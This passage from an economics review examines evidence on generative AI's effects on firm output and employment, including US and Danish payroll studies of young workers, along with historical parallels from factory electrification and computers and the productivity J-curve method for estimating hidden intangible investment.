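An experiment could avoid most of these errors if researchers randomized access to AI across whole markets as well as across individual firms. They might take 200 local markets for services such as accounting, pick 100 at random, and offer subsidized AI to a random half of the firms in those markets. The other 100 markets would receive no offers. Comparing firms without offers in the first group of markets with firms in the second would show how much business adopters take from their rivals.

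Suppose that, compared with the markets without offers, adopters increase their output by 10% and their rivals' output falls by 4%. A comparison within the same markets would give a gain of 14 percentage points. If the two groups produced equal amounts at the start, total output has risen by only 3%. If total hours have fallen by 2%, output per hour is up by about 5%, of which roughly three-fifths is expansion and two-fifths replacement. (For simplicity, every firm that receives an offer accepts it, and no other firm uses AI.)

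The researchers would need prices and quantities for every firm, and the hours worked by its employees, contractors and freelancers. They would also have to include firms that open or close, and record what each AI application does. They would need to follow the firms for several years, since firms take time to reorganize.

*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) reports field experiments at an online retailer that used generative AI in seven parts of its business. Such experiments can show that AI raised the retailer's revenue, but not whether the extra sales would otherwise have gone to other shops.

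Researchers can also look for business stealing without an experiment. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes testing whether firms with little exposure to AI do worse when rivals in the same industry and province are more exposed. The paper tests its methods on simulated firms, for which the true effect of AI is known. With real firms, selection would still be a concern, because provinces with many exposed firms may differ in other ways.

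Both designs work best where competition is local. An accounting firm may compete mainly within its own city, but a software company can take customers from rivals anywhere in the world, leaving few unaffected firms to compare it with.

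## Do payroll records show workers being replaced?

Payroll records don't clearly show whether AI is replacing workers. In the United States, employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI could do, but there is no sign of widespread job loss. Young workers' employment has also weakened in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encourage AI use than at others. Some of the weakness in jobs exposed to AI began before ChatGPT was released. Payroll records also don't include output, so researchers can't use them to tell whether AI replaced workers or employers needed fewer workers because business was slow.

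### Exposure scores and usage logs

Payroll records list people's jobs and pay but not whether they use AI, so researchers usually compare occupations by AI exposure. Many exposure scores start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes each occupation as a list of tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who created one of the most widely used scores, count a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity on it. An occupation with 20 tasks, 12 of them exposed, would score 0.6.

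Such a score doesn't indicate whether AI will take over a task or help the worker do it. It is also a prediction, and often a poor one. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers about their use of generative AI. The best of the six scores it tested explained 53% of the differences in use between occupations, and the worst explained almost none. One score implied that 54% of receptionists would use generative AI, but only 8% did.

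Usage logs show what people ask AI to do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) launched the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses Claude to match conversations to O*NET tasks. Anthropic (2026) sorts the conversations into five types. Two count as automation, where the user hands over a whole task or only reports errors back for Claude to fix. The other three count as augmentation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call complementary use. In these, the user works through a task with Claude, learns something, or gets feedback on their own work.

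Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, but augmentation was more common again in the next report, by 52% to 45%, according to The Decoder. These figures describe Claude's consumer version. Anthropic reports that most use is automated when businesses connect their own software to Claude.

Conversation logs can't show what happens to jobs. Handa and colleagues could not see users' occupations or what they did with Claude's answers, so a question about nutrition might have come from a dietitian or from someone planning dinner. A conversation counts as automation if Claude writes an analyst's entire report, even if the analyst then has time to produce two more, and as augmentation if the analyst and Claude write it together, even if the employer now needs fewer analysts.

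Classifying chat logs by task can also link work to the wrong occupation. When an economics professor asks AI to analyze data, the classifier may choose a general data-analysis task that O*NET doesn't list for professors. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. They think measures of occupational exposure based on chat logs are likely to be inaccurate.

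AI agents make the classification harder still. Anthropic (2026) found that a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code. The same article could therefore count as augmentation in chat and automation in Claude Code.

### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

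The payroll records show no widespread displacement. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment at the firms covered grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Other data also suggest no unusual upheaval so far. Brookings notes that the mix of occupations in the American economy has changed about as fast in the past three years as it did in the early years of commercial computing and the commercial internet.

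Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of exposed jobs have disappeared. Total employment in the age group fell by only 2%.

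The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. Experienced workers show nothing comparable.

Reduced hiring explains the gap better than layoffs do. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but hiring rates began to differ after 2022. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

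The decline was also steeper where people use AI to automate work. When the automated share of an occupation's Claude use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The link weakened with age. Complementary use had no clear link to young workers' employment but was associated with growth about 2 percentage points higher among workers aged 41 to 49.

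One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior workers, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce it. The result depends on usage logs, which have classification problems, but it also holds in more recent logs that include business use.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth lagged growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

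| Factors taken into account | Difference in growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education matters most, halving the estimate and leaving it only weakly significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The second explanation has some support, because the gap also appears among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without education as the two ends of a range.

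Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, roughly complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The further fall of about 17 points must have another cause, though not necessarily AI.

The pattern is much weaker in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which could easily be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau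 weights the survey may explain part of the difference.

The ADP sample also contains few very small firms. If young people found work at start-ups instead, the sample could miss many of those jobs. The 19% figure therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the whole economy.

### Declines before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used U.S. unemployment insurance claims through October 2025. They found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and leveled off after its release.

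Interest rates are one possible cause, because the Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022. Frank and colleagues' model showed a large rise in unemployment risk in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but that effect disappeared when they included interest rates. Technology firms were also reversing their pandemic hiring boom, and a 2022 tax change required companies to spread deductions for software developers' salaries over five years. However, the gap in the ADP data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

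The unemployment results conflict less with the payroll results than they seem to. Unemployment claims count people who have lost a job, while the decline in the ADP data comes from reduced hiring. Graduates who never found a first job often can't claim unemployment insurance, so many don't appear in that data.

Frank and colleagues studied graduates using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. Recent graduates also fell behind in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broad slump in the graduate job market.

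The two studies disagree about interest rates partly because they measure the effect of rates differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use each occupation's response to rate changes before 2020. That measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Frank and colleagues use the level of interest rates over time. But rates rose sharply only once in their data, so anything else that hurt exposed jobs in the same period could look like an effect of interest rates.

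Interest rates may well explain much of the early decline. They are less convincing as a reason why the gap among young workers kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

### Danish workers and workplaces

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark about their AI use, so they did not have to infer it from occupation. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. The researchers linked the responses to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared how AI users and non-users had fared since November 2022.

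Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours through December 2024, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day showed no effect. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also stayed within 2% of what the comparison predicted.

Among chatbot users, 85% said they had spent saved time on other tasks, while fewer than 10% had taken more breaks. Some of these tasks were new. Roughly 17% of users had taken on new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where employers did not. About a third of new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace.

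New tasks don't necessarily increase output. Many teachers, for example, now check homework for AI-written text, including teachers who have never used a chatbot. This takes time but teaches students nothing extra.

Young workers' share of employment also fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. It fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces, and the data rule out an extra decline of more than a third of a point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the fall, or about a quarter of it.

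### Can the American and Danish results both be right?

Both findings can be true because the studies make different comparisons. The American study compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while the Danish study compares people and workplaces within the same exposed occupations. If young people's employment in exposed occupations fell equally at firms with and without AI, the American comparison would show a decline, but the Danish one would show no difference.

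Differences between Denmark and the United States probably don't explain much. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, Danish workers use chatbots at similar rates, and young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations in both countries.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents became widespread. But a large gap had already opened in the ADP data by then. The central bank study by Bonin and colleagues, which runs to late 2025, found slower hiring at small Danish firms that had adopted AI. It defines adoption differently and covers other occupations, so it isn't a direct update, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2024 finding of no effect still holds.

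The most important difference is between exposure to AI and adoption of it. If firms were replacing junior staff with AI, the decline in junior employment should be larger at firms that use it, but in Denmark it wasn't. American evidence is mixed. Ramp's heaviest AI spenders increased their entry-level headcount, but Frank and colleagues cite a study in which junior employment fell at companies that advertised generative AI jobs, relative to other firms. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so either result could partly reflect other differences between adopters and non-adopters.

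The Danish comparison also has a weakness, because it compares workplaces with more and less chatbot use rather than workplaces with and without it. About 41% of workers had used chatbots at work where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged their use.

This weakens the claim that adoption explains at most a quarter of the decline among young workers. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of workers who use chatbots, a limit of 0.33 points for a 35-point difference in use implies a limit of 0.94 points for going from no users to all workers. Chatbot use by half of workers could then have lowered the early-career share by up to 0.47 points, which is most of the decline. The study's best estimate is still close to zero, so the data don't show that chatbots caused the decline, but they rule it out less firmly than the original calculation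 suggests.

Employers might also stop hiring junior staff because they expect AI to do the work soon. If firms with and without AI both cut junior hiring by 10% for this reason, comparing them would show no effect, even though AI caused the cuts. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility, but one experiment offers some evidence against it. According to Frank and colleagues, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans to match.

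The Danish study makes it less likely that firms using chatbots had replaced many young workers by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, when the American gap widened further and AI became far more capable.

### Replacement or weak demand?

Even a clear fall in hiring at firms that use AI would not prove that AI is replacing workers, because employment records don't show how much those firms produce. Suppose an accounting firm used to prepare 1,000 tax returns a year with ten junior accountants and now employs eight. To interpret the cut, we would need to know whether the firm now prepares fewer returns, the same number, or more.

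| Returns now | Returns per junior accountant | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100, as before | Demand fell, and AI may have played no part |
| 1,000 | 125 | The firm makes the same output with less junior labor |
| 1,200 | 150 | Output grew while junior employment fell |

A payroll record would look the same in all three cases. Pay wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, since a firm can hire fewer people without changing the salaries of those it keeps. A log of how the accountants use AI wouldn't reliably distinguish the cases, because the number of accountants the firm needs also depends on how many clients it gains by lowering its prices.

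Neither of the main studies could check whether firms that hired fewer young people kept up their sales. ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match payrolls to sales or to AI adoption. In Denmark, researchers can link workers to their employers' accounts, but the financial data available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022. With later accounts, they could make this check.

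## How did electricity and computers affect output, and after how long?

In the United States, electricity and computers each led to about a decade of fast productivity growth, but only long after businesses began using them. Factories first ran machines on electric motors in the 1880s, and manufacturing productivity began growing quickly in the 1920s. Businesses bought their first computers in the 1950s, and the productivity boom from computers began around 1995. These cases help explain why the gains from a new technology can be slow to appear, but they are a poor guide to how long AI's gains will take.

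### What makes a technology general purpose

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general purpose technologies as ones that spread to most industries, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. The need for these further inventions explains much of the delay before such technologies raise output. An electric motor is only slightly better than a steam engine at turning the same machinery. It becomes far more valuable once someone designs machines and factories around it, and each industry has to do much of that design work itself.

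Such inventions are hard to coordinate because different companies have to make them. Suppose a better motor and a loom designed for it would each cost $5 million to invent and together earn $12 million, split equally between their makers. If both companies invent, each makes $1 million. A company that invents alone loses $5 million, so both have a reason to wait. If rivals would copy the loom and leave its maker only $4 million, the loom maker wouldn't invest at all, even though the two inventions together are worth more than they cost.

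### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example in 1990, when he compared the dynamo (an electric generator) with the computer. In the factories that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes before electrification, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

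The first electric motors changed little in factories. In the 1890s, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Other factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1%. A researcher who measured the effect of electricity where a motor had simply replaced a steam engine would have found little extra output.

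The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer traveled back and forth across the building. They could also install overhead cranes and stop one machine without stopping the others. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, so they warrant the same caution as executives' estimates of AI's benefits.

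Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay mainly to old factories that still worked well enough to keep. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. When investment boomed in the 1920s, many firms built new plants designed for electric power.

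### Did the 1920s bring expansion or replacement?

The table shows how American manufacturing changed in each decade, calculated from the historical series that Devine reports.

| | 1899–1909 | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +58% | +41% | +64% |
| Hours worked | +39% | +25% | −5% |
| Output per hour | +14% | +12% | +72% |
| Capital | +86% | +71% | +8% |

The productivity gain of the 1920s can look like expansion or replacement, depending on the comparison. About nine-tenths of it is expansion when compared with 1919, because output rose by 64% while hours fell only slightly. Most of it looks like replacement when compared with 1899–1909, because output grew only a little faster than it had then, but factory hours fell slightly instead of rising by 39%.

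Neither comparison isolates the effect of electricity, because labor also became scarce. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. David and Wright calculate that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labor even without electric motors. If the new factories had not saved so much labor, the shortage might have held output down.

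If capital's share of income is 0.3, growth in capital per hour worked accounts for only about 7% of the rise in output per hour in the 1920s. The rest is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which David and Wright estimate at 5.3% a year, up from 0.2% in the previous decade. TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a technology that all of them used. But *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that growth-accounting studies attribute only a quarter to half of the decade's TFP growth in manufacturing to electrification.

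Damron provides clearer evidence of electricity's effects by comparing individual factories, using data on 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over that period. Mills that electrified raised the value of their output by about 13% and their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Employment hardly changed, so these mills gained by expanding. However, as with AI adopters, some of the extra sales may have come from rivals, and sales figures reflect prices as well as quantities.

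Redesign seems to have mattered here too. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills that used none. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison doesn't account for lasting differences between mills, such as better management, so it is only suggestive, but it fits David's account, in which factories gained little from electricity while they kept the old equipment.

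At the cotton mills, electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men and women by 3% to 5% but did not raise those of the lowest-paid. In other industries, the labor share was 3.7 percentage points lower at electrified factories than at others, although the difference was smaller and no longer significant when Damron followed the same factories over time. The task model predicts this combination of higher output, steady employment and a lower labor share when machines take over tasks cheaply and customers buy much more. The task that machines most likely took over was carrying materials around the factory, which accounted for over a fifth of the average wage bill.

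The gains may also have come faster than David's account suggests. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) finds that electricity raised labor productivity quickly and lastingly. Output and employment both grew in industries and counties where firms had been small, while productivity rose without employment growth where firms had been large. If these results are right, the long national delay came more from factories that had not yet electrified than from slow gains at those that had.

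### The computer paradox and the boom of 1995–2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth had slowed while businesses were buying computers in large numbers, a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox.

The first explanation Triplett (1998) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* is that computers made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. David and Wright cite estimates that computers provided less than 2% of the services of all business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992. If computers earn 0.5% of national income and their number grows by 20% a year, they add 0.1 percentage points to annual output growth (0.5% of 20%). If they earn 3% of income, the same growth in computers adds 0.6 points.

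Firms also changed little about how they worked. In the 1980s, personal computers replaced single-purpose machines such as word processors. Employees used them to make better-looking documents and new kinds of reports, but firms had to pay for user support, and many used them as simple terminals for their old mainframes. David and Wright compare this to the factories that added motors but kept their shafts. Some improvements, such as airline reservations by telephone at any hour, also didn't appear in measured output.

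Labor productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s, to nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group. At that rate, output per hour rises by about 30% in nine years, compared with 14% at the 1.5% rate of the 2010s. Syverson judges that the economy easily absorbed the employment effects of past booms, which suggests that this one did not come from widespread replacement of workers.

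Baslandze and colleagues note that capital deepening and TFP contributed about equally to the computer boom. Businesses therefore had to buy a lot of equipment to get the gains, whereas American manufacturers in the 1920s needed little extra capital. The two cases are not fully comparable, since the computer case covers the whole economy and the 1920s case covers only manufacturing.

Both booms also ended. Labor productivity growth fell by about half after the mid-2000s, and TFP growth in American manufacturing dropped to just under 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. A redesigned factory or office stays more productive, but the redesign raises growth only while it spreads from firm to firm. A forecast that extends a boom's growth rate indefinitely will therefore probably be too high.

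### Does AI have the three marks?

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) concluded that AI, particularly machine learning, already met all three criteria. Of the three, continued improvement has the strongest newer evidence, such as the large speedup from a newer model in METR's pilot study.

AI has spread widely but unevenly. Use is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants, according to the Economic Innovation Group paper.

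There is also some evidence of further inventions. Companies that invested in AI during the 2010s introduced new products, and start-ups in the field experiment found extra uses for AI. But these results come from individual firms and don't show that whole industries have found a new way to work, as factories did when they gave each machine its own motor. Syverson's description of AI as "plausibly" the newest general purpose technology seems about right.

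Calling a technology "general purpose" is less useful for predicting its effect on output than it appears. Damron notes that almost every list of general purpose technologies includes steam, electricity and computing, which leaves very few cases to learn from. Longer lists add lasers, railways and even the factory system, but David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. And if economists use the label only in hindsight, for technologies that eventually transformed the economy, every technology on the list will have produced large gains, however many other promising ones did not.

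### How long could AI's delay be?

Several obstacles that slowed electricity should matter less for AI. Damron found that factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometers of a hydropower plant or had more capital to invest. Sunk investment also mattered, since new cotton mills adopted electricity sooner than established ones, and 117 of the 136 that opened after 1919 used it. Most firms already own the computers and internet connections they need for AI, and they can rent the AI itself.

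However, renting AI doesn't redesign a firm's work. A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures may resemble a cotton mill that added motors to a steam-powered system. The software firms whose code reviews slowed after they adopted AI agents had a similar problem. Unlike motors, AI might help with the redesign, but managers would still have to agree on the changes and workers would have to learn new jobs.

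Britain's experience also suggests that fast adoption doesn't always bring large gains. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories got about the same share of their power from electricity as American factories did. But TFP in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience with high wages and could hire more workers with a secondary education.

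The length of past delays depends on when one starts counting. Electricity's boom began in 1919, 36 years after the first factory motor in 1883 but only 20 years after 1899, when motors provided almost 5% of factory power. The computer boom began in 1995, 44 years after the first commercial American machine in 1951 but 16 years after 1979, when computers provided less than 2% of equipment services. AI's starting date is just as uncertain. A 16-year delay counted from 2010, when some companies were already hiring AI specialists, would end in 2026, while a 44-year delay counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would end in 2066.

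David and Wright warned against this kind of prediction for computers. They thought the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that productivity had to surge. The same applies to AI, since a delayed boom and no boom look the same in national figures until the boom begins. Comparisons between firms may give an earlier sign. The case for a delayed boom is stronger if firms that have reorganized around AI pull ahead of those that have merely added it, as fully electrified mills seem to have done.

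## How do unmeasured investments hide output at first and exaggerate it later?

In the productivity J-curve, measured productivity is too low while firms build new skills and procedures, because these don't count as output. It is too high later, when those skills and procedures help produce goods and services but don't count as an input. Economists have good evidence that firms make large unmeasured investments like these, but much less evidence that the later gains reliably follow.

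### A worked example

Suppose a firm's workers and machines can make 100 units a year. In each of years 1 to 3, the firm gives up 4 units of production so that some workers can redesign its procedures around AI. Each unit given up permanently adds 0.25 units to annual output, starting the following year.

| Year | Units given up to build procedures | Extra units from procedures already built | Measured output | Output including new procedures | Measured TFP growth |
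|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 96 | 100 | −4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 97 | 101 | +1.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 98 | 102 | +1.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 103 | +5.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 103 | 0% |

True TFP never changes in this example. The firm ends up making 3 more units because it owns 12 units' worth of procedures, just as it might after buying a machine. If its people had built a machine in year 1, statisticians would have counted it as 4 units of investment, and measured output would have stayed at 100.

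Of the 5 units added in year 4, 4 come from people going back to their normal work and 1 comes from the last batch of procedures. A forecaster who took that year's 5.1% growth as a new trend would be badly wrong, since growth is zero the year after. By the end of year 3 the firm has given up 9 units in total, and it doesn't earn them all back until the end of year 6.

### The mismeasurement formula

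Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in *The Productivity J-Curve*, which they published in a journal in 2021. They start from the usual growth-accounting formula, rearranged to give TFP growth:

g(A) = g(Y) − sK × g(K) − sL × g(L)

Here g is a growth rate, Y is measured output, and sK and sL are the shares of Y that go to ordinary capital (K) and labor (L) as income.

Next they add new intangible investment, I, to output and the stock of existing intangible assets, U, to the inputs. Let η be the share of intangible investment in this larger total. Total output then grows by (1 − η) × g(Y) + η × g(I). Each input's income is also a smaller share of the larger total, so its share shrinks by the factor (1 − η). True TFP growth is therefore

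g(A*) = (1 − η) × [g(A) − sU × g(U)] + η × g(I)

where sU is the income that the intangible stock earns, relative to measured output. Subtracting true growth from measured growth gives the error:

g(A) − g(A*) = (1 − η) × sU × g(U) − η × [g(I) − g(A)]

The first term represents the missing input, the intangible stock. When that stock grows, it produces more, and the standard calculation attributes the extra output to TFP. The second term represents the missing output, intangible investment. When that investment grows faster than measured TFP, the calculation leaves out the fastest-growing part of what the economy makes.

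In the example, intangible investment rises from 0 to 4 units in year 1, or 4% of total output, so measured growth is 4 points too low. In year 2 investment stays at 4 units, but the stock produces one more unit of output, so measured growth is about 1 point too high. In year 4 both terms raise measured growth, because investment stops just as the last procedures come into use.

The missing output usually matters more at first because a firm has to build an asset before using it. The error from the missing input catches up later, as the firm uses the asset. If intangible investment and the stock of intangible assets eventually grow at the same steady rate, the two errors nearly cancel out, even when those assets are large.

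Nobody can observe U directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that it grows as fast as ordinary capital. They also follow the usual practice of treating all income that doesn't go to labor as income from ordinary capital. The formula then becomes

g(A*) = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × [g(I) − g(K)]

Suppose hidden investment is 5% of total output, measured TFP grows by 1% a year and capital grows by 3%. If hidden investment grows by 12% a year, true TFP growth is 1.4%, so measured growth is too low. If hidden investment stops growing, true TFP growth is 0.8%, so measured growth is too high, even though firms are still investing the same amount.

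### Estimating hidden assets from share prices

The formula requires a value for assets that don't appear on balance sheets, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate from stock prices. Suppose two companies are alike except that one has $10 million more in research and development (R&D) capital, and investors value that company at $20 million more. The R&D capital accounts for $10 million of the difference. They treat the other $10 million as the value of hidden assets that come with R&D, such as the skills and procedures a company needs to use its discoveries.

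Using data on American listed companies from 1962 to 2017, they estimated how much market value was associated with each dollar of different assets. The figure was almost exactly one dollar for ordinary assets and between $1.50 and $2.80 for R&D capital, depending on what else they took into account. They conclude that each dollar of R&D capital comes with roughly one dollar of hidden assets.

"The Productivity J-Curve" has no comparable company data for computers and software, so it relies on earlier research, which found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. The paper uses a slightly more cautious figure of $10, which implies $9 of hidden assets for every dollar on the books.

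With these values, the corrections differ widely:

- R&D makes almost no difference. Correcting for it lowers TFP by 1.6% at the end of 2017, because companies have invested in R&D at a fairly steady rate for decades.
- Computer hardware raises TFP by 3.2% at the end of 2016.
- Software raises TFP by 12.4% at the beginning of 2017, because software investment has grown much faster than other investment.

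Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that counting hidden assets related to computers and software puts American TFP 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. The correction depends heavily on the $10 figure. If it were $5, each dollar of software would come with $4 of hidden assets instead of $9, and the correction would be roughly half as large.

The estimates don't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Corrected TFP grew by 2.20% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.71% from 2005 to 2017, a sharper slowdown than the official fall from 1.63% to 0.40%. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, hidden investment could explain a slowdown only if the official figures had become more misleading around 2004. But most of the gap had already opened by the end of that year, when corrected TFP was 11.3% above the official level.

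At the end of the 1990s, firms were building software-related assets so quickly that official figures understated TFP growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year. The computer boom was therefore larger than it looked, which complicates the popular account that it resulted from earlier hidden investment. The later phase, when measured growth is too high, has appeared mainly for hardware, and only to a small extent.

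Brynjolfsson and colleagues also considered whether AI could already be hiding growth in 2017. American GDP growth from 2010 to 2017 was 0.55 percentage points a year below its rate before the financial crisis, a gap worth about $107 billion. Companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so each dollar would have had to come with about $3 to $4 of hidden investment to account for the gap. They consider this plausible for a single year. But to hide half a point of growth every year, hidden investment would have to rise by roughly another $107 billion each year, because a constant amount would reduce measured growth only in the first year.

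### What the method assumes about share prices

The method works only if investors value companies correctly on average, and if the value beyond recorded assets comes from know-how that goes with computers or R&D. In a stock-market bubble, share prices rise without any new know-how, and the method would count the increase as investment. A company with few competitors is also worth more than its recorded assets, because investors expect it to keep charging high prices. Well-managed companies may buy more software and also be worth more for reasons unrelated to the software.

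The estimated value of R&D varies considerably from year to year, and changes in investors' mood could explain this as easily as changes in know-how. The method also applies results from listed companies to the whole economy, and it misses any hidden assets unrelated to the investments companies record.

These weaknesses matter for AI. If share prices are high because investors are too optimistic about AI, using those prices to estimate the value of hidden AI assets would overstate output.

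### Is the curve the same in other countries?

In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (2026), Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues applied the stock-market method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They found large unmeasured investment mainly in the United States. Unmeasured software investment caused official figures to understate American TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. For software, R&D and organizational capital together, the error reached 1.6 points in 2019.

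The errors were much smaller elsewhere. For software, they stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period in Germany and Britain and close to zero in France and Japan. Only Britain showed a clear J-curve for organizational capital, with measured growth up to 0.8 points too low at first and too high after 2018. In the United States, omitting organizational capital made measured growth too low through most of the period, without the later rise.

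If these estimates are right, the United States was further ahead of Europe and Japan in TFP growth during the 2010s than official figures suggest. Bounfour and colleagues think American firms spent more on reorganizing around new technology. They expect AI to produce a stronger J-curve in the United States too, because private investment in AI is much higher there.

Their software estimates are fairly rough because they lacked data on each company's software. They mostly multiplied each company's total assets by the average share of software in its industry. Two companies of the same size in the same industry therefore appear to have about the same amount of software, even if only one has invested heavily in it.

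In some countries, investors valued a dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar, which could mean that companies had wasted part of the money. Bounfour and colleagues instead treated these values as statistical anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. They report that their conclusions also hold if they assume no hidden assets in these cases. Neither approach allows for an investment that lost value, which limits what the results can prove.

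### Hidden investment in Belgian invoices

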